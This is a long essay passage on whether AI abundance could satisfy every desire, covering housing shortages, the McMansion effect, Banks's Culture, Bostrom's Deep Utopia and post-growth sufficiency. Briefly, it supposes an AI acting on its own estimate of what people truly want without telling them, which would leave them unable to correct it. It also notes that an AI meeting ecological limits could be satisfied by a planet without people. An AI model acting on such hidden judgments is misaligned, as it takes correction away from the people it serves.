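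Researchers disagree about how many homes the United States lacks, and much of the difference comes from what each considers normal. The property website Realtor.com puts the gap at 4.03 million at the end of 2025 (*Cumulative deficit widens to 4.03 million homes*, 2026). *Estimates of a "Housing Shortage"* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, compares several others, including those of the mortgage company Freddie Mac and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains a higher figure from the consultancy McKinsey, and the White House has published the highest.

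| Estimate | Homes missing | What it compares the present with |
|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac, 2024 | 3.7 million | Households that would have formed if homes were as affordable as in 2000, plus enough vacant homes |
| Brookings, 2023 | 4.9 million | A similar calculation, based on 2006 |
| McKinsey | 8.2 million | Enough homes to cover new households and vacancies, and to end homelessness and overcrowding |
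| White House, 2026 | 10 million | Single-family building at its historical pace instead of its slump after 2008 |

Realtor.com calculates that closing its estimated housing gap would take about seven years even if builders increased construction by 50%. The figures reported by WIXX imply a similar timeline. Builders started 1.36 million homes in 2025, while about 1.41 million new households formed. A 50% increase would raise starts to 2.04 million a year, 0.63 million more than new households need, which would close a gap of 4.03 million in a little over six years. Robots that doubled or tripled construction could close it much sooner if they were free to build in the right places.

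Some economists doubt that there is a national housing shortage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that newer homes are larger and better equipped, and argues that prices adjusted for size have been mostly stable relative to income. It also cites research from the San Francisco Fed that attributes much of the difference in price growth between cities to incomes, not to limits on supply. If that is right, universal high income could push up house prices, because the cheques would raise incomes. The Congressional Research Service mentions the view that shortages exist only in certain places or for certain people. A national surplus of penthouses would not help people who couldn't afford one, and by one count the service quotes, there are only 35 affordable and available rental homes for every 100 American renter households with extremely low incomes.

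The White House blames regulation. It estimates that rules and fees add more than $100,000 to the cost of a home, and that cutting them could lead to as many as 13.2 million more homes, according to Boak (2026) in *Trump's White House*. Some of these rules have benefits. A building code, for example, may raise the price of a house but lower its heating bills. Analysts at the bank UBS, who estimate the shortage at about 7 million homes, doubt that deregulation will do much soon, according to Fortune (2026). State and local governments control most of the rules that matter.

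Better machines also cannot remove the conflict of interest between homeowners and buyers. About two-thirds of American households own their home, and many count on its value. President Trump told his Cabinet, "I don't want to drive housing prices down", and promised owners that prices would rise. A government cannot keep that promise and also make homes much cheaper for buyers. A secure universal income might soften the conflict, because people would no longer need their house to pay for their old age.

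Where governments do relax the rules, the results support the optimists. In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2023) estimated that six years later, rents for family homes were more than a quarter lower than they would have been without the change. Auckland relied on human builders, so a city with similar rules and cheap robots could probably do better. In the United States, a wave of new apartment buildings has helped raise the rental vacancy rate from 5.9% in 2022 to 7.3% in early 2026, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies.

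### When the neighbours' houses grow too

American experience suggests that if planners and robots together gave everyone a larger home, people might not enjoy it as much as they expect. The median new house grew from about 1,500 square feet in 1973 to nearly 2,500 in 2015, according to Route Fifty's *Are McMansions Making Everyone Unhappy?* (2019). Households also shrank, so the space per person in a new house almost doubled. Yet owners' satisfaction with their homes has hardly changed since 1980.

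In *The McMansion effect* (2024), the economist Clément Bellet combined three decades of surveys with the locations of three million suburban houses to test whether comparison with the neighbours could be the reason. ("McMansion" is a mocking name for a very large suburban house.) When builders put up very large houses nearby, existing owners became less satisfied with their own homes but stayed just as satisfied with the neighbourhood, which suggests that the cause was envy rather than noise, traffic or lost sunlight. The effect depended on how visible the large houses were, and those built before an owner moved in made no difference.

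Legally Sociable's *Looking at “The McMansion Effect”* (2019) describes an estimate from an earlier draft of Bellet's study. If the houses larger than 90% of those in the neighbourhood became 10% bigger, other owners would be less satisfied unless their own homes also grew by 10%. Owners of the next-largest houses were the most sensitive. Some owners extended their homes and took on more debt in response. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Comparison is the thief of joy, the case of bigger houses*, Bellet compares this to a stadium where everyone stands up to see better.

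If the estimate holds for much larger changes, doubling the size of every house would leave owners about as satisfied with their homes as before. But people have other reasons to want space. A family of five in one room, for example, needs a second room whatever the neighbours have. Bellet studied suburban owners who were already well housed, so his findings count much more against the promise that ever larger homes will make people content than against building homes for people who lack them.

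Since visibility matters in Bellet's results, luxury that nobody can see from the street may cause less envy. Robots could give every flat in a plain building a superb kitchen, although residents might still cause envy by posting photographs of it. The results also support limiting the size of the largest houses. Unlike a rule that allows only one house per plot, such a limit would not reduce the number of homes.

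### Making more good places to live

Optimists can point to at least four ways to increase the supply of good locations, each of which suits different preferences.

Replacing a 10-storey block with a 40-storey one makes room for four times as many households next to the same station, theatre and park. This would satisfy many people who want a central home or enjoy being high up. It works less well for people who want a penthouse in the sense of the top floor, because the share of residents living there falls from one in 10 to one in 40.

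**Faster transport** brings more land within reach. At 30 kilometres an hour, a half-hour journey covers 15 kilometres, so people can reach the centre from an area of about 700 square kilometres. Doubling the speed doubles the distance and quadruples the area, to about 2,800 square kilometres. In a 2014 version of their paper, Knoll and colleagues argued that much cheaper transport had held land prices down before the Second World War by opening up new land. Self-driving cars might have a similar effect even at today's speeds, because passengers could sleep or read on the way, though more cars could also cause more traffic jams. Faster transport suits people who want a garden and access to a city, but it does little for someone who wants to live in the old town itself.

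If Musk is right that work will become optional, many people will not need to live near a city. Land near offices could then become cheaper, but people would probably bid up land in the same attractive places elsewhere. The shift to working from home during the pandemic gave a small preview of this in America. The FHFA study found that the three counties where land prices rose most were rich in natural attractions, among them Teton County, Wyoming, in the Rocky Mountains.

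In July 2026 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, sketched the idea of building new towns, which would create new central streets as well as new homes. A city of 10 million people may have one famous main square, while 100 towns of 100,000 could have 100 squares, and many more people could live within walking distance of one. New towns are probably the best answer for people who want to live at the centre of a lively place and do not mind where it is.

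A town is attractive largely because of the people who already live there, so nobody wants to be the first to move to a new one. Robots could finish the cafés, schools and concert hall before anyone arrived, but the first residents would still have no friends there. This would be less of a problem for groups that moved together. New towns can attract residents, and Milton Keynes, which the British government designated as a new town in 1967, now has more than 250,000. But a new town would not satisfy someone who wants to live in Paris or around the corner from her grandchildren.

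**Virtual views** would be the easiest to copy. A screen the size of a window could show the sea to every household in a tower, even those on the second floor facing a wall. This might be enough for people who only want something pleasant to look at. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2008) tested an early version in *A Plasma Display Window?*, with 90 people who had just done mildly stressful tasks. Their heart rates recovered faster in front of a real window with a view of nature than in front of a blank wall. A screen showing the same scene worked no better than the wall. Screens have since improved greatly, and one that shifted the scene as the viewer moved might work better, but it still wouldn't let in a breeze or let a parent call down to a child on the beach.

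## When every material wish is granted: Bostrom and Banks

When Elon Musk promised everyone a penthouse, he recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a picture of the future he meant. Banks, a Scottish writer who died in 2013, set nine novels in and around a society where machines supply almost anything a person can ask for. Other AI executives admire the novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one after AI has matched human abilities. Amodei writes that the Culture's principles resemble his own.

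The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for his warnings about superintelligence, imagines even more powerful technology in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom and Banks both assume that the machines work, so if people in their worlds still want things they cannot have, the reason is not a shortage of robots. This makes these worlds useful for testing the claim that abundance would satisfy any desire.

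### Life in the Culture

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of about 30 trillion people. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, and human work has become a kind of hobby. People live for 350 to 400 years. They can switch off pain, change sex at will over about a year, and release mood-altering drugs from their own glands without side effects.

Even land is plentiful. Most people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across. Banks calculates that the matter in a planet like Earth could make 1,500 of them, each with 20 times Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people. A full Orbital would be less than a third as crowded as Earth is now. He concedes that no material may ever be strong enough to build one.

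AIs called Minds, which are far more intelligent than humans, run the Orbitals and the starships. Any citizen can propose a vote on any issue, and humans and machines have one vote each. But a Mind or another machine usually carries out the result. On a starship, Banks writes, humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Humans live well because the Minds like having them around.

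Boucher and McAvan argue that technology executives have mistaken an ironic work for a blueprint, and that Banks's novels make rule by superintelligent machines seem normal. They also acknowledge that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its rivals, so the novels are not simply a warning. More importantly, the executives overlook the question of ownership. Banks was a socialist who thought a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market. In his account, the Culture began when settlements in space broke away from nation states and companies, and it has no money or shareholders. Musk expects competition between companies to spread the benefits of AI, but nothing in the novels suggests that this would lead to the Culture.

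### What the Culture withholds

Power over other people stays scarce. The Culture tries to give people less access to power the more they want it, and it diverts would-be tyrants into elaborate games, often in virtual reality. A would-be tyrant could get a private starship and fly off to rule a backward planet, but Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, would follow and stop him from doing harm. The Culture assigns anyone who commits murder a drone that stays with them for the rest of their life to prevent another murder.

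Some pleasures stay scarce as well. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture could give every listener a perfect recording of a famous composer's new work, but far more people want to hear it in person than the venue can hold. A character quoted by JLW (2016), on a blog about economics in science fiction, says that to get tickets, people invite guests they can't stand to dinner, trade sexual favours and even agree to pregnancies. Eventually they start exchanging promises of future favours in a form that "sounds remarkably like money".

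Banks also thought that people with no hunger, disease or danger to overcome would find merely enjoying themselves "a slightly empty existence". His remedy is Contact, which tries to improve less fortunate civilisations. Few citizens work for it, so most can feel useful only through the work of others. In *Look to Windward*, a composer from outside the Culture mocks its citizens for recreating the terrors their ancestors worked hard to escape.

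Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), dislikes the Culture so much that he fights for its enemies. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks Horza wants a society that gives life a deeper meaning. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) explains why the Culture cannot provide one. Societies usually prize the qualities they depend on, so a people under constant attack admires courage and an industrial country admires punctuality. Once machines meet every practical need, no virtue is necessary, and values spread only because people find them appealing. Heath compares the result to a world in which everything is a game. But Horza's allies find their meaning in a holy war against other species, which is terrible for everyone else.

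### Bostrom's five utopias

Bostrom distinguishes several conditions that people tend to conflate when they talk about utopia. Each removes another reason for human effort. The table shows an imaginary baker's situation under each condition.

| Utopia | What has changed | What the baker still has practical reasons to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Institutions work well and people treat each other decently | Bake for a living |
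| Post-scarcity | Everyone has plenty of material goods | Help with any work that machines cannot yet do |
| Post-work | Machines do all the jobs | Exercise, study and bring up her children |
| Post-instrumental | Machines achieve every practical goal better than her own effort would | Almost nothing |
| Plastic | People can reshape their bodies and minds at will | Almost nothing, and she can also choose what to enjoy and what to want |

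In the first two, the baker's work can still matter to other people. When she loses her job in the third, she suffers what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. He thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools teach children to enjoy conversation, nature and art instead of preparing them for employment. Keynes was much less confident and dreaded the age of leisure.

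Deep redundancy begins when leisure loses its practical point too. The baker may jog partly for her health, but she doesn't need to if a pill keeps her just as fit. She may enjoy choosing clothes, but an AI that can predict her taste would choose better. She could still jog for pleasure, though in a plastic utopia a machine could give her the same enjoyment while she lay on the sofa.

### Purpose without necessity

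Bostrom first replies that if people could think of nothing else to do, the technology could at least give them permanent and safe pleasure. For those who find this too passive, he adds rich experience, such as appreciating art or scientific truths with a mind refined for the purpose. If great works eventually became boring, people could alter their minds to notice finer differences. He also includes activities that people value in themselves and never exhaust. He suggests that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

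People who want challenges can give themselves artificial purposes. A climber can reach many summits by helicopter, but she sets herself the goal of getting there on foot because the climb is worthwhile only if she has that goal. Banks uses the same idea in *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture novel that Amodei discusses. Its hero has mastered almost every game and grown bored. He lets a drone help him cheat in pursuit of a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has achieved, and is ashamed afterwards. The help is worthless to him because he wanted to win without it.

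The hardest demand to meet is for a purpose that people have not simply made up. Bostrom looks for one in ties with other people and with the past. A robot cannot fast for someone on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine cannot do so for them.

In his review of the book, *Book Review* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander finds some of these purposes gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. But he points out that most people don't make a unique contribution to the world now, and that they could continue without making one in constant bliss.

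Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year of ideal training, a weightlifting contest would mainly reward whoever missed the fewest sessions. A contest between people with artificial bodies would mostly compare the engineering. This seems too pessimistic, since people still compete at chess even though computers play much better, and a league can require ordinary bodies. Perfect prediction would be a greater threat, but a league could agree not to look at the forecasts.

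Alexander most likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the machines will not intervene. A climber who falls into a crevasse there might really die. If she changes her mind and shouts for help, the machines must either rescue her, which means her risk was never real, or let someone die who wants to live. A society could let people choose in advance whether to have a word that summons rescue, but it would still have to decide whether to allow climbs without one.

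His main regret is that Bostrom didn't write a story set in a deep utopia to test whether such lives look happy and meaningful from outside. Banks did write such stories, but he mostly set them at the edges of the Culture, among spies and mercenaries who still had dangerous work, perhaps because a contented life makes a poor plot.

Amodei worries less about meaning than Bostrom does. He writes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and that it doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains even though others do them better and nobody pays him. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that it will be harder to work out how people will support themselves. His argument is convincing for hobbies, but less so for a nurse who cares whether her patients recover, because she, unlike a swimmer, wants her help to be needed.

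### What is known about income, work and meaning

Surveys give some reason to take the worry seriously. *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* discusses Stevenson's finding that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life but are less likely to say that their life has meaning or purpose. Marinescu stresses that this correlation does not show that wealth destroys meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) found the same pattern in a survey of 132 countries, and differences in religion explained much of it. If religion is the cause, people who became rich but kept their faith might not lose any meaning.

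Marinescu also cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter of men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. They found that the men's death rate in the following year was 50% to 100% higher than expected. But these men lost their wages as well as their work, and a universal high income would replace the wages.

To separate the effects of work and income, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh simple paid work for about two months and others a similar amount of money without the work. The work improved their mental well-being considerably more than the money alone, and two-thirds of the workers would have carried on for a while without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the benefit might be smaller in a rich town with choirs and football clubs. Still, the experiment is good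 evidence that money alone may not replace everything people get from a job.

Marinescu draws on the philosopher John Danaher to explain what might be missing. If machines do everything important, people's actions no longer make much difference to the world, and they have fewer chances to do something of value for others. Her example of a good life is the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and takes photographs of trees. She thinks his attitude matters more than his job, so people could find the same fulfilment in a garden or a knitting circle.

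Marinescu doubts that this would happen automatically. Wages push people to get up and do something, and nothing comparable would push them to join a knitting circle. Rising expectations can also cancel out a gain. American women reported declining life satisfaction over several decades in which their economic position improved, and she suggests that society had begun to expect them to have both a successful career and a successful family. In a world without jobs, people might feel the same pressure to have an impressive hobby.

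### Desires that no machine could satisfy together

Some desires go unmet in the worlds that Banks and Bostrom both describe, and certain combinations of desires are logically impossible to satisfy together. The simplest example is rank, since two people cannot both be the only winner of the same race.

Desires about one's own achievements can conflict in the same way. Two scientists may each want to be the person who cures a disease. If an AI cures it first, millions of patients get what they want, but both scientists are disappointed. The AI could hold back to give the scientists a chance, but patients would die while it waited. And if a mountaineer wants to make an ascent without help from AI, the AI can only satisfy her desire by leaving her alone.

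People also have desires about how others live. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that such desires can make two modest principles conflict. His example concerns D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel whose sex scenes kept it out of British bookshops until 1960. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would rather make the prude read it.

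| What happens | The prude's ranking | The lewd neighbour's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | Best | Worst |
| Only the prude reads it | Middle | Best |
| Only the neighbour reads it | Worst | Middle |

One principle is that each man should decide what he himself reads. The other, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. Applying them gives three results:

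- Nobody reading is better than the prude reading, because the prude decides what he reads.
- The neighbour reading is better than nobody reading, because the neighbour decides what he reads.
- The prude reading is better than the neighbour reading, because both men prefer it.

The ranking of the outcomes is circular, so whichever one occurs, another would have been better. More copies of the book would not help. If each man had his own, the prude would leave his unread and the neighbour would read his, although both would prefer that only the prude read it.

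The two men could make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the neighbour promises not to. Sen objected that somebody would have to watch them to enforce it, and few liberals would welcome that. An AI could watch them very cheaply, which makes the deal more practical but no less intrusive. Robert Nozick answered that rights come first, and that society should choose only among the outcomes they leave open. This is probably the better answer for a free society, but it leaves the prude's desire about his neighbour's reading unmet. It also means that an AI meant to pursue what people "collectively really want", as Altman proposes, would sometimes have to ignore what everyone affected prefers.

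Alexander would not worry much about these unmet desires. In a footnote, he imagines that people who miss out on some scarce status symbol would still have planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss. He is right that such a world would be vastly better than this one for almost everybody. But some desires about other people matter more than a status symbol, such as a mother's wish for her estranged son to come home when he doesn't want to.

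### People who want as much as possible

Other conflicts depend on how much people want. In 2025, William MacAskill and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguished preferences that are easy to meet in a very rich world from preferences for as many resources as possible. A wish for a long, healthy life among friends is easy to meet. But someone who wants to fill the universe with as many happy people as it can hold, or with as many statues of himself, could always use more resources.

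Suppose ten people share 100 units of resources. Nine of them need only one unit each to have everything they want, and the tenth wants to build as many statues as possible. If the nine take one unit each, the tenth gets the other 91 and can build 91% of the statues he could have built with all 100. All ten do very well, which is a serious argument for optimism if most people's wants are modest.

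Suppose that one of the nine instead wants as many forests as possible. The remaining eight take eight units, leaving 92 for the sculptor and the forester. If they split these equally, each gets 46% of what they could have had alone. Making everyone a thousand times richer would satisfy the eight even more easily, but the other two could still get only about half of the total each. They would do better if they needed different resources, for example if the statues could go on bare rock where no tree would grow.

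The equal split also assumes that nobody takes more by force. People who want as much as possible have the strongest reason to seek control of resources, so they may end up with disproportionate power. Banks deals with the extreme case, a machine that tries to turn the whole universe into copies of itself, by changing what the machine wants. He assumes that wiser minds would find its goal boring, alter its software a bit and make friends with it.

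### Whether getting what one wants is good for one

A wish might not be worth granting even if a machine could grant it. The promise to satisfy every desire sounds attractive partly because people assume what philosophers call the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they want. Economists often reason similarly when they treat income as a measure of well-being, because money helps people get what they prefer.

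The theory has advantages. Under it, a monk and a racing driver can have good lives of different kinds, and no one else can overrule them. It also explains why deception is bad for people even if they never find out. A man who wants his wife to love him, and wrongly believes she does, feels satisfied even though he doesn't have what he wants. By the same reasoning, a simulation that only made people feel successful would leave many of their desires unmet.

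One objection is that people often want things because they are misinformed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that water would help and milk will make him feel worse. A robot that brought him the milk would satisfy his desire but harm him. Similarly, people with body dysmorphic disorder usually stay ill after getting the surgery they asked for.

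People can also adapt their desires to bad circumstances. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not protest, because they knew no other way of living. After they learned about their rights and their health from a government programme, they began to demand better. If well-being is only the satisfaction of desires, the programme at first made them worse off by giving them new, unmet desires. A government with the technology of Bostrom's plastic utopia could do the opposite, and satisfy all its citizens by making them want only porridge.

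Many defenders of the theory reply that only informed desires count, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. In Railton's version, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want for him, which is water. The reply also works for the village, since the women wanted clean water once they knew what it would do for them.

It works less well when somebody creates a desire in order to satisfy it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its user wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. A user with a free lifetime supply would satisfy one more desire every day, and might know all the facts about the drug, but hardly anyone would think this an improvement. Parfit suggests giving priority to what people want for their life as a whole, and most people would prefer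 a life without the drug. A company could create a similar situation by designing an AI companion that made people crave its messages and then always answered.

If the any-desire reading counted only informed desires, people would get what they would ask for if they knew better, rather than what they actually asked for, and somebody would have to work out what that was. An AI might do this well, but if it acted on its estimate without telling anyone, people could not correct its mistakes. It would be safer for the robot to tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated, offer him water, and bring the milk if he still wants it.

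## Sufficiency: enough for everyone instead of anything for anyone

Some economists and philosophers want whole societies to put what people need ahead of what they ask for, as a robot does when it offers Lonnie water before bringing him milk. They call this ideal sufficiency, but they use the word for three separate ideas: a capacity to produce enough, a duty to make sure everyone has enough, and a limit on total consumption.

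### A capacity, a duty and a limit

Albert Wenger uses "sufficiency" to mean the capacity to meet everyone's needs, whether or not a society does so. He treats it as a stage on the way to abundance. On Continuations, he calls a "post economic" humanity "a beautiful goal".

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. In his example, ten people have 40 units of food or medicine, and each needs five to survive. If they share equally, each gets four and everyone dies, but an unequal division could save eight. In *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, Chung (2016) describes Frankfurt's "enough" as a standard of reasonable contentment that may differ from person to person. Frankfurt did not define it by a list of needs.

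Ecological economists often treat sufficiency as a limit. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the World Inequality Lab*, contrasts research that treats it as a minimum (having enough) with research that treats it as a maximum (not having too much). Researchers who look for a maximum often start by estimating how far a country exceeds planetary boundaries, such as limits on carbon emissions and forest clearing.

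A person can accept any one of these ideas without the others. An engineer may calculate that robots could feed the world, yet think that nobody owes anybody food and that consumption needs no limit. A priest in a medieval famine could believe that everyone ought to have enough, even though the harvest was too small, and wish for as much grain as possible. A conservationist may want to cap farmland to save orangutans without having a view about how people should share the food.

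In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024), the philosopher Paula Casal compares two positions that both require everyone, now and later, to have enough. "Conservative Sufficiency" lets people use nature as they like once they have met that condition. "Conservationist Sufficiency" holds that when everyone has enough, people lose their best excuse for damaging nature further. If nobody went hungry, Musk's castles would be acceptable under the first position, but under the second he would have to build them without harming the environment.

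### The post-growth case on AI

Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal and to aim instead at enough for everyone within planetary boundaries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They think researchers cannot solve the alignment problem while companies develop AI in an economy that is misaligned with human well-being.

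They argue that markets respond to people who can pay, and to wants instead of needs, and that advertising heavily influences those wants. An AI that supplied whatever sells might therefore satisfy a craving for a new car, which another AI had stirred up, before meeting an old woman's need for a hearing aid.

John Kenneth Galbraith claimed in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers create the wants they satisfy. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire to read novels, and that this does not make novels unimportant. Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from. Advertising may also be weaker than its critics assume. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 American brands and found that doubling it raised the typical brand's sales by only about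 1%. But they measured each brand's advertising separately, and a lifetime of advertisements for all kinds of products could still make people want more in general.

O'Neill and colleagues make a long list of proposals, of which these matter most here:

| Proposal | Reason they give |
|---|---|
| Build AI to meet several thresholds at once, without pushing any one goal to the extreme | A machine that maximises one thing may sacrifice everything else to it |
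| Cap or tax the use of energy and materials, including for computing | When production becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more |
| Govern AI as a commons, with non-profit, cooperative or public owners | Companies racing for profit have weak reasons to put safety and needs first |
| Prefer AI tools that people direct to AI agents that act on their own | People keep their autonomy and are less likely to lose control |
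| Use the gains from AI to fund public services and guaranteed jobs | A basic income gives security but may leave a "meaning vacuum" |
| Let communities decide together how much is enough | Radical abundance could make people worse off |

The case for caps is the strongest. If a factory halves the energy it uses per lamp and then sells three times as many lamps, its energy use rises by half. A cap prevents this whatever happens to efficiency, and it leaves people free to decide how to use the energy they have.

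O'Neill and colleagues would take the thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, and its outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI told to get humanity between the rings than from one told to maximise GDP. The comparison seems right, but the Doughnut doesn't solve the alignment problem. A planet without people would meet both limits, because nobody would be there to lack anything or overuse resources. The designers would add that people must stay alive and free, but thinking of every such condition in advance is a large part of what makes alignment hard.

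They support the job guarantee with an analysis of 417 occupations. According to estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying ones. With estimates from 2023, which include language models, this pattern weakens or reverses, so AI may threaten work that people like, such as teaching and therapy. A guaranteed job would give people income and company, but it might not give much purpose to someone who knows that a machine could do the job better.

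Their claim that abundance could harm people has weaker evidence. They cite research on addiction, in which the constant pursuit of pleasure leaves people unable to enjoy anything. But the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives many years after winning. Post-growth writers also argue that extra income hardly improves well-being once people have met their needs, but the surveys by Killingsworth and others found no such plateau for most people.

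### What a decent life would take

Sufficiency is much more attractive if providing enough for everyone takes few resources. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, estimated how much energy it would take. They listed what a decent life requires and multiplied each amount by the energy needed per unit. For example, 4 kg of new clothes a year at 100 megajoules per kilogram comes to 400 megajoules, or 0.4 gigajoules (GJ).

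| Need | What their basket contains |
|---|---|
| Food | 2,000–2,150 calories a day, with a cooker and a fridge-freezer in each home |
| Housing | 15 m² per person, or 60 m² for a household of four, at about 20°C all year |
| Water | 50 litres per person a day, 20 of them heated |
| Clothing | 4 kg of new clothes a year, and washing facilities |
| Health care | Hospitals with 200 m² of floor space per bed, plus medicines and emergency transport |
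| Education | Schools with 10 m² per pupil, for everyone aged 5 to 19 |
| Communication | A phone for everyone over 10, a laptop for each household, and internet access |
| Travel | Roughly 5,000–15,000 km a year, with limited use of cars and planes |

Including the energy for shops, freight and power supply, the total is 15.3 GJ per person a year, the same as leaving five 100-watt light bulbs on all the time. For the nearly 10 billion people expected in 2050, that adds up to 149 exajoules (EJ, each a billion GJ), over 60% less than the world uses now.

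The basket includes neither cosmetic treatment nor a choice of home. Hospitals would presumably operate on the man with severe facial burns, but the basket counts floor space and energy, not treatments, so it doesn't settle where therapy ends and enhancement begins. It guarantees a warm flat but not a particular street or view. The 200 m² penthouse in the calculation for Musk's promise, shared by 2.5 people, would give each of them more than five times the floor space that the basket provides per person.

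The estimate depends on demanding assumptions. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that every building in the world is replaced with a highly efficient one and that households average four people, though the average in many rich countries is little more than two. With households of three, more floor space, more meat and more flying, the figure rises to about 24 GJ per person. With the original basket but less advanced technology, it is 26 GJ, and with both changes, it is about 40 GJ. The world total would then be just under 400 EJ, almost as much energy as people use today.

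Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, combine an updated version of this estimate with one for materials. Decent lives for 8.5 billion people would take 125 EJ (30% of the world's energy use in 2019), or 183 EJ (44%) with technology already in wide use. They would also take 28 to 40 billion tonnes of materials a year, 29% to 42% of current use. The lower materials figure assumes vegetarian diets and a shift of about half of car travel to public transport. Hickel and Sullivan stress that the basket is a minimum, and that it would still improve most people's lives. By their rough extrapolation, over 80% of the world's population lacks at least one item in it.

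Hickel and Sullivan offer these figures as an alternative to a common approach that sets the poverty line at $30 a day and takes Denmark as the model. Raising every poorer country to Denmark's average income would require at least four times the world's present output. They object that this output would include cruise ships and casinos, which aren't needed to end poverty. A defender of the Danish benchmark could answer that no country has yet provided the whole basket to everyone on so little energy, so their 30% figure rests on what engineers think is possible.

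The amount needed also depends heavily on distribution. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (2025) estimates that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed for decent living, but only about 1.5 times what would be needed if each country kept its present inequality. Hickel and Sullivan want economic planning and public provision to close the gap, but the estimates do not require this. The supplement to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* says that many different systems of ownership could, in theory, provide the basket.

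### Who decides what people need

Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min, who compiled the inventory behind the basket, included an item only if it served a basic need, didn't stop other people from meeting their own basic needs, and was either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer. A fridge passes these tests, while a facelift would usually fail. Even a careful list of needs like this one relies on what people want. People need safe food rather than a fridge as such, so the fridge is on the list partly because nearly everyone wants one.

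Parrique restates the usual defence, that needs are universal and finite while the means of satisfying them vary between cultures and periods. Adam Smith gave the classic example in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he wrote that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer in his own day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. People in both periods needed to take part in social life without shame, but meeting that need had become more expensive.

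It is hard to say when everyone will have enough, because the standard can rise with general wealth. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of their country's median. If robots multiplied everyone's income by ten, just as many people would fall below that line. This makes the line absurd as a measure of hunger, but it has some use as a measure of who can take part in society, since a child without a laptop was not left out of school in 1985 but may be today. A sensible list of what people need would probably grow with general wealth, but more slowly, in which case growth could eventually provide everyone with everything on it.

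O'Neill and colleagues would leave the decision to democratic deliberation, for example in citizens' assemblies. They suggest that a very capable AI might understand human needs better than today's institutions and could set out options for people to vote on. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to judge AI by whether it improves people's lives instead of by output. They also want people to choose democratically what to measure, and say that a gain in one part of life, such as income, should not hide a serious loss in another, such as relationships.

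Voting is better than leaving the list to experts or an AI company, but it also has problems. If advertising distorts what people buy, it can distort how they vote too. Majorities may also dismiss needs they don't share. Hearing voters might treat sign-language interpreters as a luxury, and some electorates would leave out contraception. Constitutional rights can protect minorities to some extent. Wenger suggests a right for each person to have an AI agent that is loyal to them and not to a company or the government. Such an agent could argue that its owner's case is unusual, but because of its loyalty it could hardly be neutral about what its owner needs.

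Frankfurt's standard seems to avoid the problem, because it depends on whether each person can reasonably be content. But people can learn to be content with very little, like the malnourished women Nussbaum described, while advertising or great wealth can make others discontented with a lot. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* questions making something so malleable the goal of distributive justice. Frankfurt could point to the word "reasonably", but then somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and a list of needs is one way to do that.

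### Inequality among people who have enough

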